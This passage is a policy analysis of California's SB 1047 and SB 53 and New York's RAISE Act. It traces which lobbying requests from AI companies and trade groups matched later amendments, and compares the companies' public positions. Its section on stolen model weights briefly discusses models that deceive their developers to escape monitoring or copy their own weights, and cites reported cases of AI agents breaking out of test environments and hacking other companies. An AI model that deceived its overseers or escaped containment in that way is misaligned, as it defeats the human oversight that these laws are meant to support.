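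On 16 July, the privacy committee proposed requiring independent audits, and its staff compared the alternative to letting students grade their own exams. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework and whether any part of the framework was too vague to judge compliance. The auditor would have had access to all the necessary material and sent the attorney general a short summary.

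The staff presented the audit as a way to carry out the experts' advice on outside evaluation, but the experts' reasoning was mainly about independent testing of models for danger. SB 53's auditor would have checked whether a company kept its promises, and could have given a clean report to a company that kept weak ones. The staff also cited audits in New York's RAISE Act as a precedent, but the version that passed did not include them.

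The committee approved the audit requirement despite opposition from CalChamber and CCIA. Seven weeks later, on 5 September, a new version of the bill removed it. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

That is unusually direct evidence, since the legislature's own staff give the reason, but it doesn't identify which opponents influenced the change. CalChamber is the obvious candidate. Anthropic had objected to the auditing rules in SB 1047 a year earlier, and it is listed among SB 53's supporters in September but not in July, though that doesn't show that it asked for the audits to be removed. Google is on neither of the committee's 2025 lists.

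### The other September changes

The same list contains twelve more changes. The cut in the maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million, was a smaller concession than it sounds, because the July text reserved the $10 million for a company that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. A first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as a late document, the July maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix the problem without a penalty. The September text replaced these tiers with a single ceiling of $1 million and removed the grace period, so a minor mistake could in principle cost a company more than before.

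The September text removed contractors' whistleblower protection altogether. CalChamber's coalition had asked for less in July. It didn't want the law to call contractors employees, but suggested a new category of "covered person" that would protect both groups. Anthropic had asked for contractors to be removed from SB 1047, arguing that the wording could cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. The September text went further than that problem required, because it also excluded the outside testers and auditors who look for dangers in a model, as the committee's staff pointed out.

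The July text would have made developers publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally. A company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the staff thought the most serious risks might emerge in that period. CalChamber's coalition had compared the bill's detailed disclosures to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. Under the September text, developers instead send summaries of the assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, so outside researchers can't check them.

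Two changes in the September text fit the associations' known requests poorly. The first overrode local rules on frontier models. None of the published letters had asked for this, although it suits any company that dislikes a patchwork of laws. The second raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, which made no difference to Google. The staff list this increase among the concessions to opponents, but it went against the associations' request that Wiener drop thresholds based on a developer's size.

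Not every change favoured the industry. The privacy committee had lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the lower threshold remained.

The table lists the main requests and what happened to each. "CalChamber's coalition" means CalChamber and the associations that signed its letters, including CCIA and TechNet.

| Request | Who made it | What the text did | Date |
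|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | | | |
| End the safety test before training | CalChamber's coalition | Abolished the exemption but kept the duties | June 2024 |
| Limit the shutdown duty to models the developer controls | CalChamber's coalition; open-source developers | Did so | June 2024 |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Did so, but moved its main powers to another agency | August 2024 |
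| Remove criminal penalties | Anthropic; CalChamber's coalition | Removed the penalty of perjury | August 2024 |
| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Anthropic | Limited civil penalties but kept court orders | August 2024 |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Anthropic; CalChamber's coalition | Kept them | August 2024 |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Anthropic | Kept 72 hours; SB 53 later allowed 15 days | August 2024; July 2025 |
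| **SB 53** | | | |
| No compulsory audits | CalChamber; CCIA | Removed them | September 2025 |
| No threshold based on a developer's size | CalChamber's coalition | Raised the revenue threshold | September 2025 |
| No power for the attorney general to redefine who is covered | CalChamber's coalition | Removed the power | September 2025 |
| 60 days to correct violations | CalChamber's coalition | Gave 30 days for minor first violations, then none | July and September 2025 |
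| Don't define contractors as employees | CalChamber's coalition; Anthropic on SB 1047 | Removed their protection entirely | September 2025 |
| Less detailed public disclosure | CalChamber's coalition; Chamber of Progress | Required less detail; made internal-use assessments confidential | September 2025 |
| Accept existing model documentation as a transparency report | CalChamber's coalition | Did so | September 2025 |
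| End a developer's duties once others modify its model | CalChamber's coalition | Added no such rule | September 2025 |
| Override local rules | No known request | Did so | September 2025 |

### What a match can show

A request that matches a later change didn't necessarily cause it. The match is stronger evidence of influence when the request was specific and unusual, came shortly before the change, and had only one source. Few rows in the table meet all of these conditions.

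The attorney general's smaller role in the final SB 53 has several possible explanations. The July text sent incident reports to the attorney general and let the attorney general decide by regulation which developers the law covered. The September text sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and had the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature instead. CalChamber's coalition had objected to giving the attorney general so much power. But the governor's office, which was helping to negotiate the bill, may have wanted the work under its own control. Both agencies answer to the governor, while the attorney general is elected separately. Cost is another possibility. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) reports that the attorney general's department expected to spend about $2 million a year and could not do the work without new money.

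Letters and emails between Wiener, the governor's office and the companies might settle such questions, but the legislature has not released them.

The bill texts mostly show where Google's interests lay. Google benefited from the weaker disclosure rules and the end of the audits, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did too, so the benefit is little evidence of which company asked for these changes. Google had a more distinctive interest in the customer checks for cloud companies, which stayed in SB 1047 through every amendment and did not appear in SB 53. However, Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing power, and no published letter explains why Wiener left the checks out.

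## How New York's RAISE Act was rewritten on California's model

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California's legislators were still working on SB 53. SB 53 was law by December, when Governor Hochul had to decide on the act, and she proposed replacing the sponsors' text with California's. The version due to take effect in January 2027 is mostly SB 53, with additions that New York's legislators negotiated. Tech:NYC, which represents Google, took part in the talks, but there is no public record of what Google itself asked for.

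### The governor's draft

The sponsors wanted the bill to do more than copy companies' existing promises. Assemblymember Alex Bores told Transformer that developers had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 safety commitments to the White House, and that some were releasing models without public safety documentation. When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared its requirements to seatbelts and airbags. Both sponsors later described California's law as a floor that New York should build on.

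By October, people following the bill thought Hochul was unlikely to veto it because California had acted, but they worried that she would weaken it. The legislature delivered the bill to her on 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). She had ten days, not counting Sunday, to sign it, veto it or agree on changes with the sponsors. She sent back her changes the same day, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported.

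A draft of the changes replaced the RAISE Act's entire text with SB 53's, almost word for word, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, which relies on two sources who had read the draft. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, a reprint of City & State's reporting, relies on a copy of the draft and gives the same account.

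SB 53 requires companies to report incidents, so a near-verbatim copy would have too. Axios' source said the draft no longer required companies to report security incidents, but probably meant that they would no longer have to report incidents that had not yet hurt anyone.

Legislators took the draft as a final offer. Three people familiar with the talks told City & State that neither side would compromise, and that a veto looked likely if Hochul insisted on a straight copy. A veto would have left New York with no law, but it would also have been awkward for Hochul, who had said publicly that New York was leading on AI.

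### What the legislators won back

Hochul and the legislative leaders reached a deal in time for her to sign the bill on 19 December. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* gives the fullest account of it. Legislators restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Hochul's draft had extended to California's 15 days. They also required safety frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" catastrophic risks, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The deal created a state office with broader authority than any California agency has under SB 53, and raised the maximum penalty for repeat violations from the $1 million in Hochul's draft to $3 million.

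The rewrite removed the sponsors' ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and their rule for covering companies based on training spending, regardless of revenue.

Gounardes nevertheless told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country" while technology investors were trying to write their own rules. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". By January Gounardes was more reserved, telling the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view on that". He called the result a pragmatic compromise and said he meant to return to the issue.

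Both accounts can be true, because the sponsors improved on what Hochul had offered in December but still ended up with something very different from the bill that passed in June.

The amendment moved more slowly than expected. Legislators introduced the Assembly version on 6 January 2026, the day before the session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Senate version followed on 8 January. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026) shows that it left the Senate on 28 January and reached its final form on 20 March, a week before Hochul signed it.

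The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after it became law. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, had told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators would not be doing their jobs if they missed that date. They missed it, so on a plain reading the stricter original act was in force for eight days, though there is no report that anyone tried to use it.

### The three texts compared

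The table uses the New York State Senate's text of the original act, the California Legislature's text of SB 53, and the amendment, which the New York State Senate published as *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026).

| | RAISE Act, original | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | Same as SB 53 |
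| Models distilled from a frontier model | Frontier models too, if the computing power cost over $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Safety framework | "Reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk; detailed testing procedures | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten topics |
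| Transparency report for each new model | None | Required | Required |
| Risks from internal use | No separate report | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
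| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Court orders sought by the attorney general | Yes | Not provided | Not provided |
| Special whistleblower protection | None | Employees who work on safety risks | None |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
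| Registration and fees | None | None | Both, for large developers |
| Start date | Ninety days after becoming law | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The change in who is covered does not affect Google, which exceeds both thresholds, but it matters for companies that train expensive models before they earn much. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by Ilya Sutskever that is thought to be doing large training runs without revenue. Under the amended act, such a company must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents if its model passes the computing threshold. But under both the amended act and SB 53, only large developers face fines for ignoring their duties.

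The sponsors' allies also complained about losing the rule on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. One of Lapowsky's sources said that removing the rule "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained models this way. I think this overstates what the rule would have done. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million in computing power, but its developer had duties only after spending more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a company that made one cheap copy of an American model would have had no duties under the original act.

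The ban on dangerous releases was the biggest loss. It also covered a company running a dangerous model inside its own business, because the original act counted using a model as deploying it, except for development and testing. Under the amended act, deployment means making a model available to someone else. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, but the law sets no level at which those risks are too high.

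Lapowsky notes that the new text lets a company release a model that fails its safety tests. The act itself doesn't prohibit this, so releasing such a model would be a violation only if the company had promised in its framework not to do so. The company could then pay up to $1 million.

The removal of court orders probably helps Google more than the cut in fines. A $30 million penalty would be a minor expense for a company of its size, but a judge could have stopped it from selling a model. The amended act itself provides only for monetary penalties, though the attorney general may be able to seek such an order under other New York laws, which the act leaves in place.

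Some of the changes made the act stricter. The rewrite added the transparency reports and the quarterly summaries of internal risks to the act that legislators had passed. It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 or more deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

New York copied much of SB 53 but left out its whistleblower chapter, and none of the accounts of the negotiations explains why. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act had included both whistleblower protections and third-party audits, according to MultiState. New York's general whistleblower law already protects some employees who report a danger to public health or safety, which may be one reason for the omission. It's hard to call the RAISE Act the strongest law in the country on whistleblower protection, at least.

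### What happens if someone steals a model

Suppose a hacker copies the weights of a developer's frontier model on 1 March, and the developer confirms the theft the same day. Nobody has been hurt, but the hacker can now run the model on other machines and try to train away its refusal to help with weapons. An early report would let the state warn other agencies before that happens.

Under the original RAISE Act, the developer would have had to report by 4 March, but only if the theft provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A theft by a hostile government or a criminal group would very likely have met that test, while a lost laptop that the company recovered an hour later probably would not have. The developer would have decided first whether a theft met the test, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court.

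SB 53 requires no report in that case, because it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only once someone is hurt. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone, even if it expected the thief to attack a hospital the next morning.

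The amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, so it would not require a report at this stage either. New York's shorter deadline matters only once someone is hurt. If the developer learned on 3 June that an attacker had used the stolen model to injure someone, it would have until 6 June to report to New York and until 18 June to report to California. If the incident still put lives at imminent risk, both states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

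The San Francisco Public Press reached much the same conclusion about the rewrite, and the statutes support its main point that New York gave up a duty to report a theft before it caused harm. But the newspaper is wrong to describe the original duty as unconditional. Richling told it that the sponsors saw a theft as enough of a red flag to require a report. That may well have been their intention, but the text they passed included a condition that a developer could have relied on to avoid reporting a theft.

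Both current laws require a report before harm occurs only if a model deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The developer must also judge whether the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which doesn't require an accurate casualty estimate. The newspaper describes the exception more broadly, as covering any incident that poses a catastrophic risk, and also says that companies would have to predict the scale of the damage accurately. If a model tricked its monitors and copied its own weights to another computer, both laws might well require a report even if nobody was hurt, but neither would require one if a human thief took the weights without hurting anyone.

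In California, an employee who works on these risks could also report the theft to the state attorney general. SB 53 would protect that employee if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

Events in 2026 have made the gap less hypothetical. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The original act required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, an escape that injures nobody is reportable only if the model deceived its developer in the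 way described above or the damage was catastrophic.

### Lost prevention or a common standard

Judgements of the rewrite differ widely. The San Francisco Public Press, writing before the final votes, concluded that it had removed the law's power to prevent harm and left New York to document disasters after they happened. It found that the provisions taken from SB 53 matched California's wording by about 95%, and called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in their effect.

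Hochul presented the similarity as an achievement, saying in a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* that the act built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. Newsom also welcomed it, telling California's legislators in January that New York had adopted their state's approach.

The industry had made the case for uniform rules while Hochul was deciding. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, argued that California's framework was already more or less agreed and coming into use. If New York adopted something similar, she said, "then we've just created a national standard, which is what the country needs". Uniformity saves developers work, because they can write one framework and train their staff on one set of definitions. If other states follow, developers also avoid having lawyers work through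 dozens of slightly different laws.

The original RAISE Act didn't contradict SB 53. A company could have met both reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and obeying New York's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases would not have broken any California rule. The disagreement was largely about how strict the law should be. California could later have made the rules uniform by tightening its own to match New York's.

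Lapowsky points out another weakness in the case for copying. When a state copies another state's privacy law, its residents gain new rights. SB 53 instead requires companies to publish documents and manage risks, and New Yorkers already benefit when companies do this for California. A plain copy would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of her sources saw little difference between that and a veto. That goes a bit far, since a second enforcer is useful if the first lacks money or political will.

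Hochul herself objected that the original act lacked specificity, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats the alignment with California as her answer to that objection. The original did rely heavily on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", but added that many laws have this problem. The amended act is clearer partly because it no longer requires the hardest judgment, how much risk is too much. Hochul could have kept the ban and had a state agency define the standard.

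The critics are mostly right about the duties that apply from the first day. A company that already complies with SB 53 will have to register in New York, pay a fee, report incidents faster and add some detail to its framework. The case that New York's law improves on SB 53 depends on the new office. It can write regulations, and the act allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would improve safety and transparency. Cooley notes that no California agency has a comparable general power under SB 53.

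The office might use this power to require reports of stolen weights. The act's examples include information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks to the office. They don't include theft, but the list is not exhaustive. A developer could argue in court that an agency cannot use regulation to restore a duty that legislators had just removed. The strength of New York's law may depend on whether the office is willing to defend such a rule in court.

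### Preparing to enforce the law

Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, about three months before the act takes effect. The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Spangler reports that Gilman will oversee the act's rollout.

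DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. From then on, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's costs. A large company could afford the $1,000-a-day fine for failing to file, but the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

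The statement must also disclose who owns the developer. A privately held company has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including some former owners. If the developer's ultimate parent is publicly traded, as Google's parent Alphabet is, the list covers only stakes of 50% or more.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's office, will lead the unit and that James is still hiring staff. In September, James's office had issued an alert about a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, though the portal cannot by itself stop employers from dismissing them.

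So far, DIGIT does not appear to have added any reporting duties to those in the act. Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. Newsom has also recently made proposals involving kill switches, two years after he vetoed SB 1047 and its shutdown requirement. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a bill that would require covered developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

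Aligning with California has not yet ended the federal threat to the act. Trump's December 2025 order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Cooley reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override them. When Spangler asked about Hochul's September announcement, a White House official still complained of a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" and said the most restrictive states should not set national policy.

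### Google's link to the outcome

Tech:NYC, an association that represents Google, is the most direct link between the company and the negotiations. Samuels publicly asked Hochul and the sponsors to align New York's rules with California's, and Hochul did so. Taken alone, this looks as if the association got what it wanted.

According to Lapowsky's sources, Governor Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked. The group had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, but the draft did not reflect those preferences. Lapowsky does not identify the wording, and Tech:NYC declined to comment.

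This evidence comes from anonymous people who disliked the draft, and saying that even the industry had not asked for so much helped their case. Still, it fits with Samuels's public statement, in which she asked only for a similar framework. If the sources are right, Tech:NYC's requests cannot fully explain the draft. Someone else may have wanted a near-copy of SB 53, or Hochul's staff may have chosen one because it was quick to prepare and Newsom had already signed SB 53.

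There are other possible explanations for the rewrite. Axios reported that unnamed AI companies and start-ups had urged Hochul to bring the act closer to SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC attacking Bores had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations don't affect government decisions. Gounardes blamed pressure from venture capitalists. The expected federal order also gave Hochul her own reason to avoid a law that stood out.

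The groups with ties to Google asked for different things. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice wanted a veto, while Tech:NYC wanted a version of California's law. Chamber of Progress argued in its letter to Hochul that the act had no clear policy rationale and was not urgent. Alphabet's New York filings do not show which position Google preferred.

The San Francisco Public Press says the rewrite pleased developers including Google. That is a reasonable guess, because Google had warned about a patchwork of state laws since 2024 and no longer faces a ban on risky releases in New York. But the other large developers benefited too, and the newspaper reports no request from Google to Hochul or the sponsors. Bores has not said which AI companies commented on his early drafts. If Google did, its comments would be the best evidence of what it wanted from the act.

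## Google's positions compared with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta faced the same three bills as Google, and each made a clearer public statement about SB 53 than Google did. In the table, "none known" means only that no position is public.

| Company | Bill | Formal position | Public statement | Date | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SB 1047 | Oppose unless amended | California would become one of the world's least favourable places for AI | By August 2024 | Google and associations |
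| Google | SB 53 | None known | None known | – | Associations |
| Google | RAISE Act | None known | None known | – | Associations |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support if amended; none on the final version | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | July and August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Support | Endorsed the bill | September 2025 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act | None known | Policy head criticised the original; the company welcomed the signing | June and December 2025 | Anthropic |
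| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Oppose | Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models | August 2024 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | None known | California should accept compliance with federal or European arrangements | August 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act | None known | Praised New York's law after the rewrite | May and July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Concerns | The bill threatened open models | June 2024 | Meta and associations |
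| Meta | SB 53 | None known | A "positive step" | September 2025 | Meta, after the signing; associations before it |
| Meta | RAISE Act | None known | None known | – | Associations |

### Anthropic's qualified support

Anthropic and OpenAI took opposing positions on SB 1047 in letters sent on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted on the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* quotes his letter at length.

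Amodei mainly argued that SB 1047 would make developers be honest about their safety practices. Some developers had no safety framework or only a vague one, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about what it did. The bill would require each developer to write a framework and report the results truthfully, but leave the details to the company. It would also link a developer's liability to its framework, giving it a financial reason to write a good one. Amodei expected this to push companies to invest in safety research, which he considered too young for strict technical rules.

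His remaining worries were mostly about how officials would use their powers. The attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred, which he thought left room for overreach. He also disliked the customer checks for cloud companies, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and the whistleblower protections, which he considered open to abuse. He thought the burdens would be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

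It is disputed whether Anthropic's letter amounted to support. THE Journal reported that Anthropic had "announced its support", but letters to a California governor normally state the writer's position in the subject line, and Anthropic's did not say "support". A company can also think a bill is slightly better than nothing and still prefer to wait for a better one. The letter is best described as a favourable assessment that did not ask Newsom to sign. It still differed greatly from the position of Google, which never publicly withdrew its objection.

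Anthropic was much clearer about SB 53, endorsing it on 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener removed the audit requirement. It argued that developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with competitors, and that a law would stop them from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. It also said the bill would formalise what it and other frontier developers already did.

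That argument is partly self-interested, because a company that already publishes its safety work loses little when its competitors have to do the same, but it is still a good one. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near dangerous thresholds. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, though, since a developer can revise its own framework.

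Anthropic also asked that developers give more detail about their tests than SB 53 required and that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changed. The second request is slightly at odds with its 2024 objections to a state agency with binding powers, although updating a computing threshold is a smaller task than deciding which tests a company must run.

Anthropic's comments on the RAISE Act changed along with the bill. Its policy head, Jack Clark, criticised the original version in 2025. The company welcomed the act when Hochul signed it that December, after she agreed to rewrite it on California's model. The rewrite dropped the original's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was close to what Anthropic had opposed in SB 1047, so the company could welcome the law without changing its view of the original.

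### OpenAI's move from opposition to endorsement

OpenAI's 2024 letter was more hostile to SB 1047 than Google's formal position, since it opposed the bill outright and proposed no amendments.

OpenAI (2024) argued that SB 1047 dealt with national security, since its purpose was to prevent harms such as biological and nuclear attacks. It said that federal agencies had the expertise to assess those risks, and that states that built their own teams would compete with them for a small number of specialists. OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It saw a role for states in dealing with deepfakes and bias in hiring, and in helping to build data centres.

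The point about specialists is a good one, because few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The letter was weaker on what Washington would do instead, because none of the three bills in Congress that it named as having OpenAI's support would have required a frontier developer to do anything. As the letter describes them, the bills would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education.

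The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI argued that third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. In its letter, however, OpenAI objects to neither. It argues about which level of government should regulate AI and says almost nothing about specific safety duties.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. He asked that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just said it would sign the European code, and it already had an agreement to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test its models.

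Critics made several objections:

- Signing the European code is not the same as following it, and California could not check whether a company did.
- A developer could follow the code in Europe and offer a different model to Californians.
- The agreement with CAISI was voluntary, and OpenAI could leave it at any time.
- CAISI had about a dozen technical staff and no power to regulate anyone.
- SB 53 required developers to publish safety documents that the European code required them to publish only where necessary.

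These objections are persuasive against the letter's proposal to accept a signature as proof of compliance, but less so against the general idea of avoiding duplicate paperwork. The final SB 53 adopted a much narrower version of that idea, allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reporting under a federal standard at least as strict as California's.

Lehane's letter didn't name SB 53, which may explain why the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on the bill in one place and describes it as an opponent in another. "Opponent" seems closer to the truth, because OpenAI was asking the governor for a way around state rules while legislators were finishing them.

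By the following spring, OpenAI was praising those rules. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported in May 2026 that the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was foundering and that Lehane had turned to the states as a backup. Under his plan, which he calls "reverse federalism", enough states would pass similar laws to create a national standard without Congress. Gizmodo says OpenAI "ultimately endorsed" California's law.

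*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) credits New York with showing that one state could adopt another's approach. That praise is for the amended RAISE Act; OpenAI has no known position on the original, which took a different approach from California's. OpenAI's president was a major backer of the super PAC that attacked the act's sponsor, though according to the Future of Life Institute, Lehane says that OpenAI itself does not directly fund any super PAC.

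### Meta's case for open models

Meta's June 2024 letter on SB 1047 focused on open models. Meta had more at stake on this issue than Google, Anthropic or OpenAI because it released its most capable models openly and would have faced a duty of care for copies it could no longer control.

Meta also objected to risk assessments before release and to "licensing", according to the Future of Life Institute. SB 1047 did not create a licence as such, though the auditor's certificate in its June 2024 version was close to one. The final version did not require a certificate before release.

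When Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson said that the company supported balanced regulation and that the law was "a positive step in that direction". KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* took this as a sign that other developers had backed Wiener's effort. That interpretation is generous to Meta, because GovTech had named the company among the bill's most vocal opponents and the statement came too late to help the bill pass.

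Meta also had a substantive reason to be friendlier to SB 53 than to SB 1047. SB 53 had no shutdown requirement and created no new liability for harm, so it threatened open models much less. The Future of Life Institute overlooks the spokesperson's statement and lists Meta as having no public stance on SB 53.

The institute says Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act "through" Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA, while it says industry groups with ties to Google opposed the act. Tech:NYC and CCIA represent both companies, so the different wording makes Meta sound more directly involved than Google on much the same evidence. Bloomberg Government reported that both companies had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. This is better evidence of direct involvement, and it applies equally to both.

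### Where Google differs from the other three

All four companies would prefer federal rules, but they disagreed about what states should do in the meantime. In 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic later said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws. The Future of Life Institute treats that remark as a departure from Anthropic's support for state action, but the two positions are compatible.

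OpenAI has since moved to a middle position, that states should regulate as long as they copy each other. This would address much of Google's 2024 complaint about fragmentation. Google has not publicly said whether matching state laws would satisfy it or whether it still wants Congress to override them.

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic took the clearest position on pre-harm enforcement, which was that the state should be able to punish a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one. Google's position is unclear from its complaint about SB 1047's burdens, which may have been about the court orders, the paperwork or both.

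Positions on audits are harder to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI have changed theirs. Anthropic disliked SB 1047's auditing rules and endorsed SB 53 only after the audit requirement was removed, but it supported mandatory audits in Illinois in 2026. OpenAI did not object to audits in its 2024 letter and now calls them essential. Google and Meta have no known public position of their own on audits, but CCIA, which represents both, has opposed them in California and Illinois.

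Google had less reason than Meta to fight over open models because its own, called Gemma, were far too small in 2024 to meet SB 1047's computing threshold. On this issue, its interests were closer to those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google differs most from the other three companies in how little it has said since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI made written arguments about both California bills under their own names, and Meta commented on SB 53 after it was signed. Google had many opportunities to comment. Newsom spoke at its San Francisco offices on 7 August 2025, a month before SB 53 reached its final form, though his public appearance there is not evidence that Google raised the bill with him.

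Google does not avoid state AI legislation in general. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that the company is helping to draft state rules on chatbots while pushing for exemptions. Chatbot rules apply directly to products that Google sells to the public, so it may have cared more about them than about SB 53. It may also have done similar work on the frontier bills that no reporter discovered.

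### The AI Safety Index on policy engagement

The Future of Life Institute's index is the outside assessment that covers the four companies' lobbying most fully. Its July 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The grade for information sharing and public messaging comes closest to a grade for lobbying. Anthropic got B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got B-, and Meta got D+.

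These grades are a poor way to rank the companies' lobbying. Policy engagement is only one of ten indicators in that category. Others include whether a company publishes its models' instructions and answered the institute's survey. The reviewers also decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. Google's B- therefore doesn't mean they thought its lobbying was fairly good.

In their comments, they called Google "largely uncooperative on policy" and pointed to a gap between its political conduct and the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis has compared AI's risks to climate change and said the world must not be as slow to respond to them. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out.

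This difference might be one reason Google says so little about frontier bills, because a strong statement either way would have exposed a disagreement between its leaders. But there is no direct evidence for this, and Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024 despite Hassabis's warnings.

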